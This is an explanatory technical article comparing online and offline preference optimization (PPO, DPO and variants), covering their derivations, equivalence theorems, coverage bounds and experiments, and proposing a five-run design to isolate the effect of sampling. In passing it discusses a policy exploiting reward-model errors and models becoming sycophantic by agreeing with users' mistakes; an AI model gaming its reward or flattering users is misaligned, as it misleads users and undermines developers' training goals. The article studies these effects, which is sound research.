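# Online and offline preference optimization: how the training method affects generalization and side effects

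## How PPO and DPO use the same preference data

Preference optimization is a late stage in training a language model, in which developers adjust the model using comparisons between answers. By then the model has learned to continue text from a very large corpus, and it has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to reproduce example answers. SFT offers no way to mark an answer as bad, so preference data adds one. Each item contains a prompt and two answers, and a person or another AI model has marked one as better (the chosen answer) than the other (the rejected answer).

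Developers have two main ways to use such data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a separate model to score answers, let the language model write new answers, and adjust it according to the scores. The usual algorithm for this is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. Direct preference optimization (DPO), published in 2023, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a scoring model. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) noted that ChatGPT and Claude were trained with PPO, while the best results on academic benchmarks often came from DPO.

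A single preference pair is enough to show how the methods work. In an example from *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a user asks for places to visit in Paris (the prompt $x$). One answer recommends Notre-Dame, and the other advises the user to avoid Paris and plan a trip to the countryside. If an annotator prefers the first, it is the chosen answer $y_c$ and the second is the rejected answer $y_r$.

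Both methods treat the language model as a policy, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is a probability distribution over possible answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. This product is tiny for long answers. The useful quantity is how much more or less likely an answer is under the policy than under a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference model is usually the SFT model.

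### The PPO route

PPO needs a score for every answer, but the annotator gave only a choice. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the two. It makes the probability that $y_c$ beats $y_r$ depend on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of three points raises it to 95 percent. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to the score of every possible answer to the Paris question would not change them. The DPO derivation depends on this property.

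The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns such a score. Developers train it by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all the pairs, which pushes the score of the Notre-Dame answer above that of the countryside answer. The two Paris answers are not used again after this, so they affect the final policy only through the reward model.

The next stage needs only prompts. The policy writes its own answers, and training pursues this objective:

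$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The notation $y \sim \pi_\theta$ means that the answers are sampled from the policy, the model being trained. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those answers. It is zero when the policy and reference agree, and it grows as the policy shifts toward answers that are unlikely under the reference.

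The coefficient $\beta$ sets how many reward points are subtracted per unit of that shift. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference, while a small one lets it move further to raise its score, including by exploiting the reward model's errors. At $\beta = 0$, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if that answer was strange.

In a typical round, the policy samples an answer to the Paris question, perhaps one about the Louvre that no annotator saw. The reward model scores it, usually with a single number at the last token. In the standard set-up, which Shao and colleagues describe in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), training also subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at each token. Another network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect from each point in the answer. The advantage is the actual reward minus the expected reward. The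 update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

PPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. Once a token has become, say, 20 percent more likely than when the policy sampled it, raising its probability further no longer improves the objective. This makes it reasonably safe to take several update steps on one batch before the policy generates a new one.

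### The DPO route

Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), started from the same objective and looked for its exact solution. Write the KL term out as an average, divide everything by $\beta$ and flip the sign. The task is now to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log w(x,y)\big], \qquad w(x,y) = e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

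This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the weights $w$. The trouble is that the weights, added up over all answers, do not come to 1 and so are not a probability distribution. Dividing them by their own sum, $Z(x)$, fixes that and changes the objective only by a constant. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is

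$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/$\beta$). If two answers are equally likely under the reference and one scores a point higher, the optimal policy is 2.7 times as likely to produce the higher-scoring answer when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$.

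Nobody can compute this policy directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. The way around the problem is to solve the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. That formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What is left contains nothing but probabilities that a computer can work out. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, fit it to the annotators' choices exactly as one would fit a reward model, and the result is the DPO loss:

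$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_c) - \rho(y_r)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is the answer's log-ratio, the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. The DPO loss is the reward-model loss above with each score replaced by $\beta$ times this log-ratio. This is why the paper's subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

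Suppose that partway through training, with $\beta = 0.1$, the Notre-Dame answer has a log-ratio of +2. The policy gives it $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the probability that the reference does. The countryside answer has a log-ratio of −1, so its probability has dropped to about 37 percent of its starting value. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, and the margin between them is 0.3. Since $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.574$, the loss is $-\log 0.574 \approx 0.554$, down from $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ at the start of training, when both log-ratios were zero.

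The next update will raise the log-probability of the chosen answer and lower that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(-0.3) \approx 0.43$, down from 0.5 at the start. Pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin have little further effect. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so log-ratios of −1 and −4 would also give 0.554, even though the chosen answer would then be less likely than before training.

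As in PPO, a smaller $\beta$ takes the policy further from the reference. For a margin of 3, the two log-ratios must differ by 30 when $\beta$ is 0.1 but only by 3 when $\beta$ is 1.

DPO doesn't require the policy to generate any text during training. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert writes the loss in four lines of code and notes that computing the reference model's probabilities once, in advance, can cut peak memory by about half.

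### GRPO, IPO and SimPO

Several later methods modify part of PPO or DPO. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, is close to PPO but has no value function. The policy answers each prompt many times, 64 in the original training run. Each answer's advantage is the difference between its score and the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1 would get advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, removing the value function leaves two sets of model weights in memory, the policy and the reference. GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss.

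On the DPO side, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, worried about pairs on which the recorded preference is unanimous. With one annotator per pair, that is every pair. Bradley-Terry can match a 100 percent preference only with an infinite difference in reward, and the DPO loss accordingly keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios widens, whatever the value of $\beta$. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), sets the gap a target:

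$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

Here $\tau$ serves the same purpose as $\beta$. With $\tau = 0.1$, the target is 5, so training increases the Paris pair's gap of 3 and would reduce a gap of 8.

Meng, Xia and Chen dropped the reference model altogether in *SimPO* (2024). Their reward is $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token, and the chosen answer has to win by a fixed margin $\gamma$:

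$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

The aim is to rank answers in training by the same quantity that determines which ones the model will produce. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) observes that under DPO, the ranking used in training often disagrees with the ranking that determines what the model produces. DPO, IPO and SimPO all have contrastive losses, which raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

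### Three distinctions that people often merge

Using "online" to mean PPO and "offline" to mean DPO, as many writers do, conflates when the responses are generated, who or what generates them, and what evaluates them.

Offline training uses answers and labels collected before training begins, while in online training the policy writes new answers at every step and they are judged immediately. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the range between the two with a single number, $s$, which is the number of updates between refreshes of the model copy that generates the answers. Online training has $s = 1$, offline training has $s = \infty$, and the values they tried in between (5, 10 and 100) are semi-online. Labels in the literature are looser. For example, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference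 Learning* (2026) lists several "online" variants of DPO but notes in a footnote that they are strictly only partly online, since they collect data in batches.

Answers are on-policy if the model being trained generates them in its current state, and off-policy if they come from people, another model or a clearly earlier version of the same model. PPO's samples can be a few updates old, but they usually still count as on-policy by convention.

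Guo and colleagues point out that offline DPO is off-policy from the first update onward, even if the starting model wrote every answer in the fixed dataset, because the policy changes while the answers don't. An online run can also include answers from elsewhere, so *BPO* (2024) treats on-policy learning as a special case of online learning. Lambert, though, uses "on-policy data" for any completions from the model being tuned, even in a dataset fixed in advance. When a paper uses the phrase, readers have to check whether the authors sampled answers once or kept sampling during training.

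DPO can use a separate reward model to judge answers, but it can also use other judges. In Guo and colleagues' version of online DPO, which has no reward model, the current policy generates two answers, a larger language model picks the better one, and the policy is trained on the pair with the ordinary DPO loss. Lanchantin and colleagues ran online DPO with a reward model, which scored a batch of fresh answers to each open-ended prompt, and they paired the best answer with the worst. For mathematics problems, they used a program that checks the final answer and paired a correct solution with an incorrect one.

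| Set-up | When the answers arise | Who writes them | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO in standard RLHF | During training, every few updates at most | Current policy | Yes |
| GRPO with a mathematics checker | Every update | Current policy | No |
| DPO on a collected dataset | Before training | People or other models | No |
| DPO on pairs from the starting model | Before training | Starting model | Optional, for labeling |
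| Semi-online DPO (Lanchantin and colleagues) | Every $s$ updates | Recent version of the policy | Yes, or a checker |
| Online DPO (Guo and colleagues) | Every update | Current policy | No |

The loss and the source of the answers are thus separate choices, at least for contrastive methods. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran IPO both online and offline, changing only where the answers came from. PPO, however, is designed for samples from the policy, and Tang and colleagues saw no clear way to run it offline.

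### The claim of equivalence

Rafailov and colleagues offered DPO as an easier way to pursue the same training goal as RLHF, because the RLHF pipeline was complicated and often unstable. Lambert recalls that when the paper appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most supposedly aligned models had only been through SFT. If the RLHF objective has an exact solution that one can fit directly to the preference pairs, then the reward model and the sampling loop seem unnecessary.

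People didn't find data and settings that made DPO work well until about the fall of 2023. DPO then spread quickly, and open models from late 2025 such as Olmo 3 and LFM2 still used it, with LFM2 training on semi-online data. Lambert thinks DPO leads to a good model but not the best one.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirm that PPO and DPO have the same optimum if the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the reward model fully minimizes its loss. Real training runs meet these conditions only approximately.

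In most reinforcement learning, sampling is worth the extra work because the environment returns the true reward for whatever the system tries. Tang and colleagues point out that RLHF is different. The reward model that scores the new answer about the Louvre was trained on the same preference pairs that DPO uses, and no annotator ever sees that answer. (The AI annotator of Guo and colleagues does judge the new answers, so it adds information from outside the dataset.) Since PPO and DPO use the same pairs and the same starting model and, in theory, have the same optimum, it is unclear why it should matter whether the policy writes its own answers during training.

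## Why the same preferences can produce different models

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) formalize this puzzle as two theorems, then investigate why real training runs contradict them.

### When both methods must reach the same policy

Like a reward model, a policy defines a score for any answer, namely its log-probability, which is a sum over tokens:

$$r_\pi(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

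If reward models and policies can express the same set of scoring functions, and training always finds the best one, then fitting a reward model to the preference pairs is the same problem as fitting a policy to them. If the best-fitting policy is $\hat\pi$, the best-fitting reward is $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$.

In the simplest version of the theorem, the second stage of RLHF uses a bonus for spreading probability over many answers instead of the KL penalty. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to $\exp(\hat r)$, which makes it $\hat\pi$, the same policy that direct training would have produced.

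A second theorem extends the result to DPO and RLHF with a reference model. It adds the condition that the network can represent the policy that minimizes the DPO loss over all possible policies. Neither proof depends on how many pairs the dataset contains or which answers they cover.

If the two model classes differ, the methods may not be equivalent, and either one can perform better. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) concludes that the performance gap depends on which class is too limited to contain the right solution. It also finds that the methods differ in how efficiently they use a finite dataset, and supports both claims with experiments on small models.

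The data processing inequality makes the puzzle harder, because it implies that processing data can't add information about its source. A reward model is derived from the preference pairs and the pretrained network it started from. DPO has access to both, so the reward model can't supply information that DPO lacks. Swamy and colleagues add that anyone with the reward model could in principle compute its best policy without sampling.

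So fresh samples can't provide any more information about what people prefer, but they may still help training find a good policy or keep the policy from drifting.

### An answer that no comparison mentions

Xu and colleagues had earlier reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They proved that if the reward model fits the preference pairs as well as possible, every policy PPO can reach also minimizes the DPO loss. But PPO can't reach some of the other policies that minimize that loss.

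Their example has one prompt and three possible answers. The dataset contains a single comparison, in which the annotator preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| PPO solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One possible DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Write $a$ and $b$ for the policy's probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$. The equal reference probabilities cancel, and the DPO loss becomes

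$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\right)$$

This reaches zero when $b = 0$, for any positive $a$. The policies (1, 0, 0) and (0.1, 0, 0.9) are therefore both minima, although 90% of the time the second produces an answer that no annotator compared with anything. PPO can't end at the second policy because its optimum multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so an answer with zero reference probability keeps zero probability for any finite reward.

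The example doesn't contradict the equivalence theorems, because the reference probability of $y_3$ is exactly zero. Swamy and colleagues' proof for DPO adds $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the reward of each answer, which is defined only if the reference probability is positive. If the reference probabilities were 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 instead, PPO could also end at (0.1, 0, 0.9). The reward model would have to score $y_2$ far below the others and $y_3$ above $y_1$ by $6.1\beta$, or about 0.6 points when $\beta = 0.1$. Such a reward model fits the data perfectly, since the only comparison doesn't involve $y_3$.

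A language model computes its token probabilities with a softmax function, which never returns an exact zero. The example therefore doesn't show that PPO is safe from unlabeled answers in real networks. The preference data don't determine the value of those answers under either method, and the outcome depends on how the reward model extrapolates, the strength of the KL penalty and when training stops.

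Xu and colleagues also ran a small test with neural networks, using eight prompts, eight answers and an incomplete set of comparisons. DPO and the reward model both overvalued some answers missing from the data. DPO raised the probability of one such answer from 0.11 under the reference model to 0.23. PPO kept the probability of such answers low despite its reward model's errors, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty. So DPO's tendency doesn't require an exact zero, but the test is too small to estimate how large the effect is in a language model.

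Their evidence from a real language model is harder to interpret. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with DPO on comparisons from the SafeRLHF dataset, and 55.4 percent of its answers were safe. When they fine-tuned the model on safe answers from the same dataset before applying DPO, 71.8 percent were safe. They attribute the gain to a smaller mismatch between the model's answers and the dataset's. But the extra fine-tuning also trained the model directly to give safe answers, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

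### How much of the answer space the data must cover

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) objected that Xu and colleagues' construction lets DPO make arbitrarily large errors about reward and requires unanimous preferences, which imply an infinite difference in reward. They showed that DPO can fail even when neither condition holds.

Suppose that, in the same three-answer example, the reference model never produces $y_3$ and DPO's implicit reward is almost right, just 0.01 too low for both $y_1$ and $y_2$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of each of these two answers is $e^{-0.1}$ times its optimal value. The remaining 9.5 percent or so of the probability has to go to $y_3$. Because the reference never produces $y_3$, the KL divergence is infinite and the RLHF objective is minus infinity.

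To generalize this, Song and colleagues measure coverage by how much more often a policy gives an answer than the source of the data does. In their analysis the source is the reference model. Global coverage requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}} \quad \text{for every policy, prompt and answer.}$$

Global coverage must hold for every policy, including one that always gives the same strange answer, so the reference must give every possible answer a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. An open-ended prompt has so many possible answers that $C_{\text{glo}}$ must be astronomically large. Local coverage requires a bound only for policies within some KL distance of the reference, so its constant, $C_{\text{local}}$, is never larger than the global one.

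If $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the data, the shortfall from the optimal policy is at most on the order of

$$C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \;\text{ for DPO}, \qquad C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \;\text{ for RLHF.}$$

RLHF gets the smaller constant because its policy can't move arbitrarily far. Suppose that the reward model's scores always lie between $-R$ and $R$. The reference model has a KL divergence of zero from itself, so the best policy has to earn back in reward whatever it loses to the KL penalty. It can gain at most $2R$, and therefore

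$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le 2R/\beta$$

For scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 20.

DPO's implicit reward is a log-ratio that can grow without bound on answers outside the dataset, whereas developers routinely clip or normalize a reward model's scores. The DPO loss includes $\beta$ and the reference model, but applies them only to the answers in the preference pairs. The KL divergence in the RLHF objective is measured over answers the current policy generates, so estimating it directly requires new samples from that policy.

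However, a policy can have a small KL divergence and still have poor coverage. If it gives 10 percent of its probability to an answer that has a probability of one in a million under the reference model, the KL divergence can be only about 1.1, but the ratio of the two probabilities is 100,000. Song and colleagues acknowledge this problem and assume that the local constant is reasonably small.

HyPO, a method used to test the role of the KL penalty, trains on the usual fixed pairs with the DPO loss. The policy also generates new answers, but these are used only to estimate the KL divergence, and no reward model or annotator judges them. When a 2.8-billion-parameter model was trained to summarize Reddit posts, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4 to 50.5 percent and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2 to 46.4 percent.

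This resolves part of the puzzle, because the samples helped by providing information about the policy itself, without adding any about preferences. HyPO still fell short of published PPO results, and Song and colleagues suggest that better generalization by the reward model might explain some of the remaining gap.

Swamy and colleagues agree that coverage contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it. They note that SimPO performs well without a reference model. They also found a gap between online and offline DPO when both used the same loss and the same kind of regularization. This second observation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the DPO loss restrains the policy on the answers in its training data, and in an online run the policy generates those answers. The same formula therefore regularizes the two runs on different answers.

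### Judging an answer and writing one

Swamy and colleagues' own explanation is that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. A reward model can read a whole summary and check whether it contains the main point. A policy has to choose the first word with a view to every summary that could follow. In the idealized theory, the value of the next token is

$$Q(x, y_{\le t}) = \log \sum_{\text{completions of } y_{\le t}} \exp\big(r(x,y)\big)$$

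A simple reward $r$ can therefore correspond to a complicated policy, even though each determines the other mathematically.

Neural networks often learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, so limited preference data may be enough to find a good, simple reward model but too little to determine a good policy directly. In that case, online training considers only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that a direct search restricted to those optimal policies would give the same result as RLHF, but they know of no practical way to do this without training a reward model first.

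*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* used the same summarization task and Pythia models, and GPT-4o compared each summary with one written by a person. Every run used the DPO loss. For the online runs, the starting policy generated 25 summaries per post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a training pair. The reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as offline DPO.

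| Training | Win rate, 1.4B model | Win rate, 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The training here was "online" only in a loose sense. To save computation, the researchers sampled all the answers once, before training on them, and did not refresh them as the policy changed. The experiments therefore show the value of a new batch of the model's own answers, ranked by a reward model, but not what continuous sampling adds.

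The researchers considered five rival explanations:

- **Fresh samples are valuable in themselves.** Tang and colleagues had reached this conclusion after ruling out other causes. Swamy and colleagues reply with the information argument, and have no experiment that tests the claim directly.
- **Offline training regularizes poorly.** This is the coverage argument, which they accept as a partial cause.
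- **Extra samples make optimization easier.** They nearly tripled the online training data by adding prompts. Win rates rose by only about half a point, from 56.1 to 56.6 percent for the smaller model and from 60.8 to 61.2 for the larger.
- **Reward models make better use of varied data.** They replaced the human comparisons with pairs written by the SFT model and labeled by GPT-4o. On this narrower dataset, an online round still raised the offline DPO model from 56.8 to 65.2 percent.
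- **Reward models generalize better than policies.** The evidence supported this one. Ordinary reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, and they were also better at picking the best of many new summaries. But this leaves open why two models with the same starting point and data should generalize differently.

The experiment with GPT-4o labels is also evidence against a large role for the reward model. In this experiment, unlike the main one, the SFT model generated the answers for both runs. Online DPO from the SFT model reached 58.8 percent, only 2 points above offline DPO, compared with a gap of 6 points in the main experiment. Much of the 6-point gap may therefore be due to the different sources of the answers, although the source of the labels also changed between the experiments.

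In support of their account, Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. They then tested tasks on which judging should be no easier than writing. When the model had to write two-word summaries, an online round raised the win rate only from 21.9 to 23.2 percent. When they scored summaries by their word overlap with a hidden human summary (a metric called ROUGE-L), an online round didn't improve the score, which was 0.354 before and 0.352 after.

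Both results fit the prediction, but they also fit other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better, and Song and colleagues' analysis also suggests the gap should be smaller. In the ROUGE-L test, the score depended on a human summary that the reward model wasn't given. A reward model that can't predict the score won't help, whatever the reason for its usual advantage.

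The account also implies that the gap should vanish with unlimited data. The gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points when the researchers varied the amount of data, and they conclude that even the full dataset is far too small to close it.

Other researchers have confirmed that the two kinds of reward model generalize differently. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that DPO's implicit reward fits the training data about as well as an explicit reward model but does worse on new data, especially when the distribution shifts. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute that the difficulty of writing responses causes this gap.

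A policy's implicit reward can provably rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the model started with a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a correct answer, its implicit reward could separate correct from incorrect answers perfectly and the model would still almost never write a correct one.

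One experiment tested whether an implicit reward model has to learn to generate correct answers in order to recognize them. It used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. After training, the implicit reward model told correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3 percent accuracy on new networks, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0 percent, but it didn't generate any correct routes. At least on this task, a model can learn to recognize correct routes through a policy's probabilities without learning to generate them. Summarization may be different, but the result removes the general argument for expecting DPO's implicit reward to be worse.

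Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two models compute a score. An explicit reward model uses the network's internal representation of an answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings, whereas an implicit reward model uses the probabilities of the answer's particular tokens. Raising the probability of one token lowers that of its alternatives, including tokens that would begin a paraphrase of the same answer.

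In one test, explicit and implicit reward models were trained to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both were perfect on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2 percent of the time.

### Predictions for prompts outside the data

None of these theorems applies directly to new kinds of prompts. Song and colleagues assume that training and test prompts come from the same distribution, and their coverage conditions concern unseen answers to familiar prompts. On an unfamiliar prompt, the policy's behavior depends on how its network generalizes, so applying the predictions there means assuming that tendencies on familiar prompts carry over.

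If the conditions of the equivalence theorems held, PPO and DPO would produce models with no systematic differences on any prompt. A repeatable difference between two models trained on the same preference pairs would suggest imperfect optimization or different model classes.

Xu and colleagues' analysis suggests that DPO may move probability toward answers that the preferences neither support nor reject. The direction of this shift would depend on details such as the random seed and the learning rate, so a comparison needs several runs. PPO's sampling stage can also use unlabeled prompts. If developers have such prompts from the new domain, they can include them, and the reward model and KL penalty will apply to the model's answers to them during training.

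The coverage account predicts that offline training will cause more unintended changes in the model's behavior. A model trained online should keep more of its starting behavior, including any faults. However, a fall in the chosen answer's probability (likelihood displacement) doesn't prove that training damaged the model. Song and colleagues proved that, in a simplified linear model, DPO can lower the probability of every answer in the dataset while raising the probability of the best answer, which the dataset doesn't contain.

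Swamy and colleagues expect the online advantage to grow on tasks that require long-range planning, such as extended conversations and work by AI agents, and to shrink on tasks where judging an answer is as hard as writing one. Their account also implies that if online training succeeds by finding a simple rule, the resulting model would apply that rule widely even when the rule is wrong. For example, a reward model that had learned to favor long answers could make the policy wordy on prompts where no annotator had rewarded length.

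Razin and colleagues found that which kind of reward model generalizes better depends on how the test data differs from the training data. They trained explicit and implicit reward models on general chat data, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The explicit models were more accurate when the answers were paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, but the implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code. If online training has an advantage because of its reward model, that advantage should therefore be clearest when familiar content appears in new words, and may disappear in a new subject area. However, these tests measured how well the models ranked answers, and a policy that ranks paraphrases badly can still write good answers.

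## Setting up a comparison that isolates the sampling

Suppose a model trained with PPO agrees with users' mistakes more often than a model trained with DPO. PPO's fresh samples could be the cause, but switching from DPO to PPO usually changes other things too.

| What changes | Typical DPO run | Typical PPO run |
|---|---|---|
| Writer of the answers | People or other models | The current policy |
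| Judge of the answers | The original annotators | A reward model |
| Renewal of the answers | Never | Every update, or every few |
| Loss | Contrastive, on pairs | Clipped updates on single answers, with a value function |
| KL penalty | Implicit, on the dataset's answers | Explicit, on the policy's own answers |
| Prompts | Only those with labeled pairs | Any prompts |
| Number of updates | Often several passes over the data | Often one pass |
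| Tuning effort | Many settings, because runs are cheap | Fewer settings, because runs are expensive |

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, controlled more of the factors on this list than most comparisons do. They gave both methods the same 13-billion-parameter starting model, the same labeled pairs and the same prompts. But DPO made three passes over the data and PPO made one, PPO's learning rate was twice as high, and $\beta$ was 0.05 for PPO and 0.01 for DPO. They chose these settings in pilot runs to get good results from each method. This makes the overall comparison fair, but it can't show which of the differences between the two setups caused the difference in results.

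Prompts alone can have a large effect. When Ivison and colleagues ran PPO on prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems, their best model scored 62 percent on the test, up from 46 percent before PPO. Those prompts had no preference pairs, so ordinary DPO couldn't have used them.

Unequal tuning can also create a gap between online and offline results. Swamy and colleagues tuned offline DPO extensively and got scores well above those in earlier work. Tang and colleagues varied the learning rate, $\beta$ and training length of their offline runs but kept the online runs at one setting. Both decisions favor the offline side, which makes an online advantage in these experiments more believable. Tuning a new online method but running DPO at default settings favors the online side.

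### Five runs from one checkpoint

A developer can separate most of these causes with five training runs that start from the same SFT model and use the same prompts. Before the runs, the developer trains a reward model on the original pairs and freezes it.

| Run | Answers | Labels | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | From the dataset | Original annotators | DPO |
| Relabeled | From the dataset | Reward model | DPO |
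| Sampled once | From the starting model | Reward model | DPO |
| Resampled | From the current policy, throughout training | Reward model | DPO |
| PPO | From the current policy, throughout training | Reward model's scores | PPO |

Each run differs from the one above it in a single entry, except the last, which switches to PPO and so also uses the scores differently.

**From original to relabeled.** Relabeling changes only the pairs where the reward model's ranking differs from the annotators'. The preference models of Tang and colleagues matched roughly 70 to 90 percent of their training labels, and at that accuracy relabeling would reverse 10 to 30 percent of the pairs. This could help if the reward model corrects careless annotations. It could do harm if the reward model learned to favor agreement with the user in general, when annotators may have preferred it only when the user was right.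 A change in sycophancy at this step would point to the reward model, since the policy hasn't yet generated any answers.

But the reward model was trained on these pairs and may have memorized some of the labels, so the step probably understates its errors on new answers. Holding back some pairs from reward-model training gives a better estimate of its accuracy.

**From relabeled to sampled once.** The starting model now writes two answers to each prompt, and the same reward model picks the better one. This tests the source of the answers, but the new answers also differ from the old ones in quality, length and the score gap within each pair. Swamy and colleagues paired the best of 25 answers with the worst, which makes the average gap about 3.5 times that between two random answers if scores are normally distributed. Sampling only two answers avoids such a large gap. The developer can also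 select pairs whose score gaps and lengths match those of the original dataset.

It also helps to check whether the original answers are off-policy at all. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes a test on 2,000 prompts that compares the probability a starting model assigns to its own answers with the probability it assigns to the dataset's. Every starting model in the test tended to assign higher probability to its own answers, but other models may not. Tang and colleagues had first fine-tuned their model on both the chosen and the rejected answers, so the dataset was already close to what the model would write. With a starting model like that, finding no difference at this step would reveal little about off-policy data.

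**From sampled once to resampled.** This step changes the sampling schedule and keeps the loss, the prompts and the judge fixed. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places training with resampling between offline DPO and full reinforcement learning. Of the four steps, this one is the most informative about whether *online* training matters.

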